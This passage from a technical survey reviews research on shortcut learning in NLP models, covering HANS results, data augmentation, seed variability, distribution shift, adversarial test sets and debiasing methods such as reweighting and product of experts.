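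A good result after retraining can also be misleading. After retraining on 100 examples from a set about numbers, ESIM recovered all the accuracy it had lost on that set but became much worse at MNLI. About a third of the set's hypotheses contained *more than* or *less than*, and 95% of those were neutral, so a model could improve by learning this artifact without learning any arithmetic.

McCoy and colleagues retrained their four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs generated from HANS templates, which enlarged the training set by about 8%. BERT and ESIM then scored close to 100% in all six groups, and SPINN scored at least 90%. DAM still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right, because it ignores word order and so cannot distinguish who called from who was called. BERT's MNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%, while DAM's fell from 72.4% to 66.0% and SPINN's from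 67.0% to 63.9%. Three of the four models were therefore able to fit these sentences, but had not learned to do so from MNLI alone.

The models might still have memorised the 30 templates, so McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. In each, they left six kinds of pair out of the added data and tested the models on those six. The table shows some of BERT's results.

| Kind of pair left out | Entailed? | MNLI only | MNLI plus other kinds |
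|---|---|---|---|
| *The senators mentioned the artist / The artist mentioned the senators* | no | 0% | 100% |
| *The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor / The senator saw the actor* | no | 1% | 93% |
| *Probably the artists saw the authors / The artists saw the authors* | no | 8% | 84% |
| *The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists / The presidents saw the tourists* | no | 39% | 8% |
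| *The senators were helped by the managers / The senators helped the managers* | no | 0% | 0% |
| *The authors were supported by the tourists / The tourists supported the authors* | yes | 100% | 0% |
| *Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors / The banker ran* | yes | 100% | 3% |

The successes show that BERT had learned more than the individual templates. But averaged over all thirty kinds, accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 12% to 56% while accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 98% to 73%. Overall accuracy on unfamiliar kinds therefore rose only about nine points, from 55% to 64%. Much of the improvement on non-entailed pairs came from BERT answering "non-entailment" more often.

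The passive sentences show how the added data could create a new shortcut. When McCoy and colleagues left out the entailed passives, the only HANS-like passives in training were non-entailed, and BERT labelled every entailed passive in the test as non-entailed. When they left out the non-entailed passives instead, BERT labelled every non-entailed passive in the test as entailed.

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on Dasgupta and colleagues' comparisons, which use different words and a construction absent from HANS. On short non-entailed comparisons, accuracy rose from 28% after training on MNLI alone to 73% after the HANS-like data was added, and BERT still labelled all the entailed ones correctly. This is better evidence of general learning than the results on the withheld templates, because a simple shift towards "non-entailment" would have lowered accuracy on the entailed pairs. But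 on long comparisons, accuracy rose only from 26% to 33%, which McCoy and colleagues suspect is because most HANS sentences are short.

### A few hundred swapped sentences

The result with 30,000 added pairs doesn't show whether BERT learned the relevant grammar from them or already knew it. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) compares two explanations for BERT's failure. One, which the paper calls a missed connection, is that BERT had learned about subjects and objects from general text, but too little in MNLI required it to use that knowledge. The other is that BERT lacked the knowledge. If the first explanation is right, a few examples of one construction should be enough to improve BERT's performance on others.

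Researchers took sentences from MNLI and swapped the subject and object, without checking whether the results sounded natural. For instance, *This small collection contains 16 El Grecos* became the premise for *16 El Grecos contain this small collection*. After they added 405 such pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, BERT labelled all of HANS's subject-object swaps correctly. With 101 pairs, it labelled only 53% correctly.

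The benefit spread to other constructions. With 1,215 added pairs, average accuracy on all non-entailed overlap pairs rose from 28% to 73%. On pairs such as *The judge behind the manager saw the doctors* and *The doctors saw the manager*, it rose from 41% to 89%. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%, but BERT became worse at recognising entailed overlap pairs. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not help, so BERT needed examples in which word order mattered.

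These results favour the missed-connection explanation for most of the overlap pairs. Passives were an exception, with an accuracy of only 13% after the same training, and Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may have lacked the knowledge it needed for them. The improvement was also smaller for the subsequence pairs, so a model that has learned that word order matters can still rely too heavily on an unbroken run of shared words.

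### A hundred training runs

The BERT scores in the 2019 table came from one trained model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues compared a hundred, which differed only in random details of fine-tuning and had almost identical MNLI scores. Their accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs varied much more:

| Non-entailed pairs | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
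| All lexical overlap pairs | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject-object swaps | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – sentences with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| – passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All subsequence pairs | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| All constituent pairs | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The well-known score of 0% on swaps was therefore at the bottom of the range, and another run could have scored much higher. But every run did badly on the subsequence pairs.

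On MNLI, any two of the models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

The way HANS was built magnifies the variation. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, separated two sources of it. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a model labels example i correctly and 0 if it does not. Over repeated training runs, the variance of accuracy on N examples is:

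Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ), where the second sum covers every pair of examples with i < j

The variance in accuracy between runs depends on how much the answers to individual examples vary and how often the answers to different examples change together. Over ten runs of BERT, the standard deviation on HANS was 1.51 percentage points, but it would have been 0.10 if the answers had varied independently. On MNLI, the corresponding figures were 0.24 and 0.18.

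Examples from the same HANS template are so alike that a model tends to get them right or wrong together. A thousand of them contain much less information than a thousand varied sentences, and a small change in the model can change the score a lot. Zhou and colleagues found similar instability on HANS with RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained model, so the problem is not limited to BERT.

The variation does reflect real differences in what the models learned, however. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied the same hundred models by blending the weights of two at a time:

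blended weights = α × (weights of model A) + (1 − α) × (weights of model B)

They varied α from 0 to 1 and measured the blend's error on MNLI. The error stayed low when both models did well on the overlap pairs, and also when both did badly. When one did well and the other badly, the blend had a higher error than either model alone. The models therefore fell into two groups, separated by a region of weights with higher error on MNLI.

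Models in the smaller group tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger group were more sensitive to grammar but also more likely to follow the constituent heuristic. A model can therefore score well on sentences with swapped words and still rely on another shortcut that requires some grammar.

### Whether to blame the data, the model or chance

All hundred models had the same training examples, so MNLI alone cannot explain why one scored 0% on swaps and another 66%. *BERTs of a feather* suggests that training can reach many solutions that fit the training data equally well, and that small chance differences decide which one a model reaches. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) uses the term underspecification for the general problem that models which do equally well on in-domain tests can behave differently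 on harder ones because of arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, which sets the random parts of training. The paper found examples in image recognition, medical imaging, health records and language.

The choice of model also matters. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained several models on the same MNLI data and measured their accuracy on HANS as a whole, averaged over five runs:

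| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT, smaller version | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT, larger version | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, smaller version | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 89.1% | 77.1% |

RoBERTa has the same design as BERT, but its developers pretrained it on about ten times as much text. Since the NLI data did not change, the difference between 49.9% and 77.1% must come from the models and their pretraining.

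Longer fine-tuning also improved HANS scores. The smaller BERT had scored 53.8% on HANS in the 2019 study, after the usual three passes through the training data. Tu and colleagues found that its MNLI accuracy levelled off at about that point, while its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth pass. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) also reports much better HANS scores after more than ten passes. Longer training may not help every model, though. On a dataset of paraphrased questions, Juneja and colleagues found that models near the edge of the weaker group could move towards the better one, but those deep inside it stayed there.

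None of this rules out the data as a cause. All hundred BERT models did badly on subsequences, and a few hundred extra examples were enough to correct the errors on subject-object swaps. MNLI seems to be consistent with several rules and to give models little reason to learn the right one. Changing either the data or the model can remove much of the failure on HANS, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it comes from the data.

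The hundred BERT models all shared one pretraining run, so they may understate the variation. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, repeated BERT's pretraining 25 times and released the resulting models, so that others could test whether a finding applies to the training method or only to one copy of the model. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found that the choice of seed still noticeably changed the scores of newer large language models after fine-tuning, even on ordinary benchmarks.

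A HANS score is also a poor predictor of performance on other out-of-domain tests. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on SNLI or MNLI and tracked their scores on seven other datasets, including HANS. At each stage of training, they calculated how much better or worse a model did on each dataset than its in-domain score would predict. They checked whether a model that did unexpectedly well on one dataset also did so on another.

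Performance on the same two datasets could rise and fall together for one model and move in opposite directions for another, with no consistent pattern. Boglioni and colleagues used at most 128 training examples, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands from which BERT had learned its shortcuts, so their result may not hold for models trained on all of MNLI. But it is a reason to doubt whether a model that does well on HANS will also do well on other unfamiliar data.

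## How much of the failure on other data do these correlations explain?

McCoy and colleagues designed HANS so that shortcuts would fail on it. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how much harm shortcuts do on ordinary text from another source.

A shortcut can lower a model's score on new data in two ways. If the clue it relies on is missing, the model loses the correct answers it would have got by using that clue. If the clue appears with a different label, the model also makes mistakes it would not otherwise have made. But new data usually differ in other ways that can also lower the score.

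### New texts, same instructions

MNLI's matched and mismatched test sets differ in genre, but workers wrote the hypotheses for both in the same way. Gururangan and colleagues scored three models on both sets and on the hard items in each, which a hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong:

| Model | Matched | Mismatched | Matched, hard | Mismatched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72.0% | 72.1% | 55.8% | 56.2% |
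| ESIM | 74.1% | 73.1% | 59.3% | 58.9% |
| DIIN | 77.0% | 76.5% | 64.1% | 64.4% |

Every model scored at least 22 points higher on the easy items than on the hard ones, in both the old and new genres. Stable accuracy across genres is therefore no evidence that a model has avoided shortcuts.

New texts can lower scores more in question answering. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) consists of questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues collected four new test sets with nearly the same instructions, interface and pay as SQuAD. They tested more than a hundred existing models and answered about a thousand questions per set themselves. The table gives the average loss in F1, which here measures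 how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one.

| Source of the new paragraphs | Loss for models | Loss for the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

Miller and colleagues attribute the larger losses to the source text rather than to the annotation. They also checked whether the new sets contained more questions of difficult types. On Reddit, the different mix of answer types would explain a loss of only two or three points.

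The experiment rules out a change in how workers wrote the questions, but models could still be relying on shortcuts. A shortcut such as "choose the name closest to the question's words" might work in an encyclopaedia article but fail in a rambling post.

Models with higher scores on SQuAD also scored higher on the new sets. Each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.4 extra points on the Amazon reviews, and a linear fit was close (R² = 0.89). If developers had raised their SQuAD scores mainly by exploiting quirks found only in SQuAD, scores on the other texts should have stopped rising. The results don't rule out shortcuts that work on both kinds of text, because these would raise both scores.

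Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, found that question-answering datasets share shortcuts. They ranked models trained on SQuAD by their accuracy on five other datasets, and again by their reliance on five known shortcuts. They measured reliance by comparing accuracy on SQuAD questions that a shortcut can solve with accuracy on those it cannot. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

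The match with the shortcut ranking was close for TriviaQA (τ = 0.81) but very weak for NaturalQuestions (0.09). SQuAD's own in-domain test (0.70) matched it more closely than two of the five out-of-domain datasets did. A model trained on TriviaQA also relied on the shortcuts about five times as much as one trained on SQuAD. A good out-of-domain score can therefore come from a shortcut that the training and test datasets share.

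### Another dataset for the same task

In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) trained six models on SNLI, MNLI or both and tested them on SNLI, MNLI and SICK. Accuracy on a different dataset was on average 24.9 points lower than on the test set that matched the training data. The table shows results for two of the models.

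| Test set | Training set | ESIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| SNLI | MNLI | 66.4% | 80.4% |
| MNLI | MNLI | 76.8% | 84.0% |
| MNLI | SNLI | 59.2% | 75.5% |
| SICK | SNLI | 54.3% | 56.9% |
| SICK | MNLI | 47.9% | 55.0% |

BERT trained on MNLI lost 3.6 points when tested on SNLI instead of MNLI, while BERT trained on SNLI lost 14.9 points when tested on MNLI instead of SNLI. The researchers took this as a sign that training on several genres helps. However, SNLI is an easier test than MNLI, so the drops reflect the difficulty of the tests as well as the effect of the training data. Comparing the two models on the same test is fairer. The model trained on MNLI was 10.0 points behind the other on SNLI, and the model trained on SNLI was 8.5 points behind on MNLI. By this measure, the training data with more genres had no advantage.

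After training on either SNLI or MNLI, BERT did no better on SICK than a model that always chose the most common label, which would score about 57%. Differences in what the labels mean may explain part of this failure. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis noticed that SICK seems to use "contradiction" only for something close to logical contradiction. In one SICK pair, one sentence describes a child running over fallen leaves and the other describes a child lying on a gravel road covered with dead leaves. SICK labels the pair neutral, presumably because the sentences could be about two different children. BERT predicted "contradiction", which would be correct under SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe the same scene.

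An error of this kind comes from correctly applying the rule in the training data, not from a shortcut. The paper prints only a few errors, from two of the six models, so it is unclear how common this kind is. Relabelling a sample of SICK according to SNLI's instructions could show how common it is.

Unfamiliar spelling and wording can also cause failures without any change in the labels. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) reports lower accuracy after edits that keep the meaning, such as replacing the word *man* with an emoji.

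### Correcting for the clues

If clues in the hypotheses cause much of the loss, a model trained to ignore them should do better on other datasets. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, tested this by weighting each training pair by roughly 1 / p(label | hypothesis), which cancels the advantage of guessing from the hypothesis. A pair gets a weight of about 1.1 if the hypothesis alone makes its label 90% likely, and 10 if it makes the label 10% likely.

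They also measured whether the clues carry over to the new data, using a score called AUC. A value of 0.5 means the training set's clues are useless there, and a value below 0.5 means they mislead. The table uses the weights that came closest to removing the clues.

| Training set → test set | AUC of the clues | DIIN's accuracy | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI matched | 0.63 | 62.0% | 54.5% |
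| SNLI → SICK | 0.63 | 52.1% | 52.7% |
| SNLI → JOCI | 0.51 | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| MNLI → SNLI | 0.65 | 68.5% | 61.4% |
| MNLI → SICK | 0.61 | 56.7% | 57.2% |
| MNLI → JOCI | 0.46 | 41.2% | 48.6% |

Reweighting produced only one large gain, 7.4 points, where the clues were misleading. It lowered accuracy in transfer between SNLI and MNLI, where the clues still helped. The gains on SICK were about half a point and could be due to chance. DIIN's accuracy had dropped by 35 points between SNLI and SICK, so the hypothesis clues explain very little of that failure, at least by this test. The test may underestimate their effect, because heavy weights on a few unusual pairs also make the training data less informative. Reweighting lowered in-domain accuracy by eight to ten points.

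Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, penalised a model during training if its representation of the hypothesis revealed the label. They trained the model on SNLI and tested it on twelve other datasets. It beat the ordinary model on nine of them, but the average gain over all twelve was only 1.2 points. That figure is optimistic, because they chose the strength of the penalty separately for each test set, using development examples from the same source.

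Their other method, which paired some hypotheses with random premises, produced much larger gains on a few datasets, including 31 points on SICK. But on four of the five datasets where the method helped, the new accuracy was within two points of what a model would get by always choosing the most common label. The gains on those four may have come from the model choosing that label more often.

A more recent result also suggests that these correlations explain a modest part of the failure on other data. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, trained BERT on MNLI while blending its representations of typical examples with those of untypical ones that had the same label. This raised accuracy on a challenge set from 62.4% to 75.6%, but average accuracy on ordinary data (MNLI's mismatched set, SNLI and SICK) rose only from 68.7% to 71.5%.

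BERT's in-domain accuracy was about 85%, so the method closed roughly a sixth of the gap. This is only a rough estimate of the share due to shortcuts. The true share could be larger, because the method may leave some shortcuts in place, or smaller, because the method may also help for unrelated reasons.

### Small changes to familiar examples

Switching datasets changes many things at once, so some researchers kept the original examples and changed only a sentence or a word. Their experiments date from 2017 to 2020, and developers have long since replaced the models they tested.

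In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a decoy sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. To write the decoy, a program replaced some of the question's names, numbers or adjectives, inserted a made-up answer and turned the result into a statement. For the question *What city did Tesla move to in 1880?*, it produced *Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881*. Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

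Adding one randomly chosen decoy sentence to each paragraph lowered the average F1 of sixteen models from 75.4 to about 47. When Jia and Liang instead tried up to five decoys and kept the one that hurt each model most, the average fell to 36.4. People's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 with a random decoy. In the four models the researchers studied most closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers came from the decoy.

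The models evidently relied on finding a sentence that resembled the question. Retraining one of them on paragraphs with decoys raised its score on such paragraphs from 34.8 to 70.4. But it scored only 39.2 when the researchers moved the decoy from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used different made-up answers. It seems to have learned to ignore the last sentence, which is another shortcut.

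In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) made NLI hypotheses by replacing a single word or short phrase in premises from SNLI's training set. For example, they changed *The man is holding a saxophone* to *The man is holding an electric guitar*, which is a contradiction under SNLI's rules. Crowd workers checked the 8,193 pairs, 87% of which were contradictions. Estimated human accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI.

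| Model trained on SNLI | SNLI | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% |

KIM is a version of ESIM that can also look up relations between words in WordNet, a hand-built dictionary database. Its much smaller loss suggests that the other models lacked knowledge of word meanings. ESIM's accuracy also depended heavily on how often the two swapped words had appeared in contradictions during training:

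| Earlier contradictions with the same two words | ESIM's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 10–49 | 92.1% |
| 50–99 | 97.5% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

ESIM correctly labelled 96% of the pairs that swapped one colour for another, but only 3% of those that swapped planets, which SNLI rarely mentions. It scored 99.7% on synonyms such as *happy* and *joyful*, but Glockner and colleagues think this was because the sentences shared so many words, not because the model recognised synonyms. The errors may therefore have come from both a shortcut and a lack of knowledge, with the model predicting entailment when most words matched unless it had learned that the differing words conflict. Better word knowledge would correct many of these errors without removing the shortcut.

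In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to test examples from ten datasets, usually so that the correct answer changed. The experts did not look for edits that would fool a particular model. The original example and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every version right. The ten datasets did not include SNLI or MNLI; the table shows results for four other tasks.

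| Task | Original score | Edited score | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |
| Questions with arithmetic (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| Grammatical analysis | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3% |

The paper concludes that models have overfitted to artifacts in the datasets. This probably caused some of the losses, since the edits keep most of the original wording and a model that relies on that wording will repeat its old answer. But some of the DROP edits also made the questions harder by adding steps of reasoning. When the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. Their largest drop was on Quoref, where the model's score fell by 15.1 points.

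The grammar result also shows that a model can fail in this way on data not known for annotation artifacts. In *They demanded talks with great urgency*, the last three words describe the demanding, but in *They demanded talks with local US commanders*, the last four describe the talks. If the model's errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right about 30% of the time (0.647 × 0.460). It got both right only 17.3% of the time, so it often gave the same analysis for both. It may have learned which words usually go together in English, a preference that need not come from annotators.

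### Varying the correlation in the training data

Testing a model on changed examples can show that it relies on the wrong feature, but not how it learned to. To establish that a correlation in the training data causes a failure, researchers need to train models with and without that correlation, keeping everything else the same.

Belinkov and colleagues built an artificial task in which a premise entails a hypothesis if both start with the same letter. They added the letter *c* to every entailed hypothesis in the training data but not in the test data. The ordinary model learned to look only for the *c* and scored 50% on the test, the same as guessing. Versions with strong enough penalties for using the hypothesis alone scored 100%, so the model could learn the real rule.

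*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) tested planted correlations in newer language models by fine-tuning OLMo-2 models of three sizes on artificial data that linked sentence structure to subject area. The models generally did worse when a familiar structure appeared with a different subject. Such experiments show that a correlation can cause a failure, but not how much of BERT's drop in performance between SNLI and MNLI comes from clues such as *not* and *sleeping*, because a planted correlation can be much stronger and simpler than those clues.

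A study of real data could draw two training sets of equal size from the same pool of examples, one in which the clue is correlated with the label and one in which it is equally common under every label. The two sets should match in topic, sentence length, vocabulary and the proportions of the labels. Suppose that models trained on the first set score 70% on another dataset, models trained on the second score 74%, and models trained on that dataset's own examples score 85%. The correlation would then explain 4 points of the 15-point gap.

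Each figure would have to be an average over many training runs, because *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* found that reliance on shortcuts varies with the random seeds for both pretraining and fine-tuning. Researchers could also vary the strength of the correlation in several steps. If accuracy on the other dataset fell steadily as the correlation grew stronger, the drop would be less likely to come from an accidental difference between two training sets.

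## Why does training favour the shortcut, and can a different training method prevent it?

Ordinary training adjusts a model to lower its average loss over the training examples. The loss on one example, measured in nats, is usually −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is zero when p is 1 and grows as p approaches zero. A model that gives each of the three NLI labels a probability of one third has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, on every example.

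### How little a model gains by learning the exceptions

McCoy and colleagues counted the pairs in MNLI's training set that support or contradict each of the three heuristics that HANS, their challenge set of sentences where word overlap is misleading, tests for. Each row includes the pairs in the rows below it.

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
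| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

Suppose a model follows the overlap rule but is suitably cautious about it. Whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, it gives entailment a probability of 2,158/2,419, or 89%. Its loss is then 0.11 nats on each supporting pair and 2.23 on each exception. If neutral and contradiction count as one label, the average over these pairs is:

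0.892 × 0.114 + 0.108 × 2.227 ≈ 0.34 nats

A model that learned every exception could reduce this to zero. But the training set has 392,702 pairs, so its average loss would fall by only:

2,419 × 0.342 / 392,702 ≈ 0.002 nats

That is about a five-hundredth of the loss from pure guessing.

The true gain may be even smaller. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negative word and the hypothesis does not, as in *I don't care* and *I care*. A model can get these right with another shortcut, by answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise is negated. Learning the remaining 128 exceptions would lower the average loss by about 0.0013 nats.

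This calculation is only a rough guide, because it ignores pairs that share most but not all of their words, and because a model with BERT's 110 million adjustable numbers could memorise the exceptions without learning any grammar. It also explains only why training does little to make a model drop the overlap rule. A model that used the sentences' meaning would fit the 2,158 supporting pairs just as well, so something else must explain why models learn the overlap rule first.

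### A preference for simple features

One likely reason is that neural networks tend to learn simple features before complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues studied it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), using artificial data in which several numbers each predicted the label. A single cut-off on the simplest number separated the two labels. The labels alternated in bands along each of the other numbers, so a classifier needed several cut-offs to separate them.

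In one dataset, the simple number allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex number allowed 100%. The networks scored about 95%. Their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers scrambled the simple number, but scrambling all the complex ones made no difference. The networks scored 100% after training on data without the simple number, which shows that they could learn the complex ones.

Image classifiers behaved similarly. Each picture showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck, and the networks relied entirely on the digit, even though one of them could distinguish the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when it could not use the digit.

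Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such studies used partly artificial data because a feature is hard to define in general. Counting shared words is probably simpler than working out who did what to whom, but neither study tested this on text.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, found a similar order of learning in text. They added a digit to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training pairs, and the digit represented the correct label in up to 90% of those pairs. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test pairs with the right digit and almost 0% on pairs with a wrong one. But a digit that represents the label is a much cruder clue than word overlap.

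### What pretrained models learn from rare exceptions

Pretrained models do better on HANS than models without pretraining, and Tu and colleagues attribute this to the MNLI examples that are exceptions to the shortcut. They counted 727 non-entailed pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, fewer than one in 500 training pairs. McCoy and colleagues had found 261, perhaps because the two groups treated punctuation or word forms differently.

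Tu and colleagues removed increasing numbers of non-entailed pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the most word overlap, and retrained the models each time. This lowered accuracy on HANS, but removing the same number of random pairs did not. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models did no better than chance. That is about 25,000 pairs, so the models had probably learned from pairs with partial overlap too. Pretraining helped the models learn from exceptions to the shortcut, but they still needed some exceptions in the training data.

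The models also learned the exceptions slowly. BERT's accuracy on new MNLI pairs levelled off after about five passes through the training data, but its accuracy on the exceptions among them kept rising until about the tenth. This explains why longer fine-tuning improves HANS scores.

Some exceptions are harder to learn than others. In a dataset of paired questions from the website Quora, models must decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Only 247 of its 364,000 training pairs contain the same words but differ in meaning. On PAWS, a challenge set of such pairs, the smaller RoBERTa scored 42.6%, hardly better than a BERT without pretraining (40.6%). Tu and colleagues then trained models on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set. The models soon reached 100% on HANS, but reaching 90% was difficult on PAWS, where the sentences are longer and more complex.

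### Giving easy examples less weight

If exceptions contribute too little to the average loss, a developer can give them more weight. Many methods start by training a biased model that can use little except the shortcut. The examples this model gets wrong are probably exceptions, while the rest can probably be solved with the shortcut.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, built a biased model from a few measures of word overlap, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that appear in the premise. They trained BERT on MNLI and weighted each example by 1 − b, where b is the probability that the biased model gives to the correct label. If the biased model gives entailment a probability of 90%, an entailed pair gets a weight of 0.1. If it gives the correct label a probability of only 5%, as it might for an exception to the overlap pattern, the pair gets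 a weight of 0.95 and counts more than nine times as much. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 69.2%, while its MNLI accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.5%.

Weighting works less well if the shortcut rules out one label without identifying the right one. Clark and colleagues added to each hypothesis a code that indicated a wrong label 97% of the time. A biased model that sees the code can exclude that label but has to guess between the other two, so it gives the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, and all the weights are nearly equal. When the codes were random at test time, a model trained with these weights scored 70.4%, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training and 78.9% for a model trained only on random codes.

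He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, deleted every training example that a biased model labelled correctly. BERT's MNLI accuracy dropped from 84.5% to 65.5% when the biased model was a hypothesis-only classifier, and to 54.9% when it saw both sentences but ignored word order. In the second case, the F1 score for entailment on HANS's lexical overlap pairs fell from 67 to 5, because BERT had learned something close to the rule that overlapping words indicate non-entailment.

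### Multiplying the predictions of two models

Clark and colleagues and He and colleagues also proposed, independently, a gentler method called a product of experts. They first train the biased model and then freeze it. During the main model's training, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each label and rescale the results to add up to 1:

combined(label) = main(label) × biased(label) / sum of the same product over all labels

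Training lowers the loss of the combined prediction but changes only the main model. At test time, the main model works alone.

Suppose the training pair is *The doctors visited the lawyer* and *The lawyer visited the doctors*, labelled neutral. The biased model predicts entailment because the two sentences contain the same words.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
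| Main model at first | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Combined at first | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Main model later | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Combined later | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

The size of the correction to the main model's score for the correct label is 1 minus the combined probability of that label. It starts at 0.90, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training. When the main model is 90% sure of the right answer, the correction is still 0.33, compared with 0.10 in ordinary training, so training continues to strengthen whatever evidence against entailment the model has learned to use.

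If the correct label had been entailment, the combined prediction would have given it a probability of 80% from the start. The correction would have been only 0.20, so training would have done little to teach the main model the overlap rule. He et al. show that the correction disappears when the biased model is certain and right, and that training is the same as usual when the biased model gives every label the same probability.

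The mathematical justification assumes that, for a given label, the shortcut feature is independent of everything else in the example. Clark and colleagues tested a case that violates this assumption. They added one code that often named the correct label and another that showed whether the first was reliable. The biased model saw only the first code. When the second code marked the first as unreliable, the main model learned to cancel out the biased model's prediction, and gave the label named by the first code a probability of 22.5% instead of about 33%.

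Their solution was to let the main model learn how much to rely on the biased model for each example. This raised accuracy on the artificial test from 71.9% to 75.8%. On HANS, though, it brought BERT only to 64.0%, or 66.2% with an added penalty for ignoring the biased model. The researchers chose the penalty's strength using the test set itself, but the result was still worse than with simple weighting.

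### Finding shortcuts that nobody has named

Building these biased models requires knowing the shortcut in advance. Utama and colleagues avoided this by training a copy of BERT on 2,000 MNLI examples, going through them three times. They expected so little data to teach it mainly surface patterns. Ten copies trained this way scored 79% to 85% on development pairs that a simple overlap model could solve and 56% to 59% on the rest. The gap was similar when the researchers divided the pairs by whether a hypothesis-only classifier could solve them, so the copies had learned to use both word overlap and clues in the hypothesis alone.

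In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) trained a much smaller model, with about 4 million parameters, on all the training data. It scored 67% on MNLI. They then examined 1,000 training examples that the model got wrong with high confidence. It predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and nearly all of these had a negative word in the hypothesis. It predicted entailment for 51%, and in most of these the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words.

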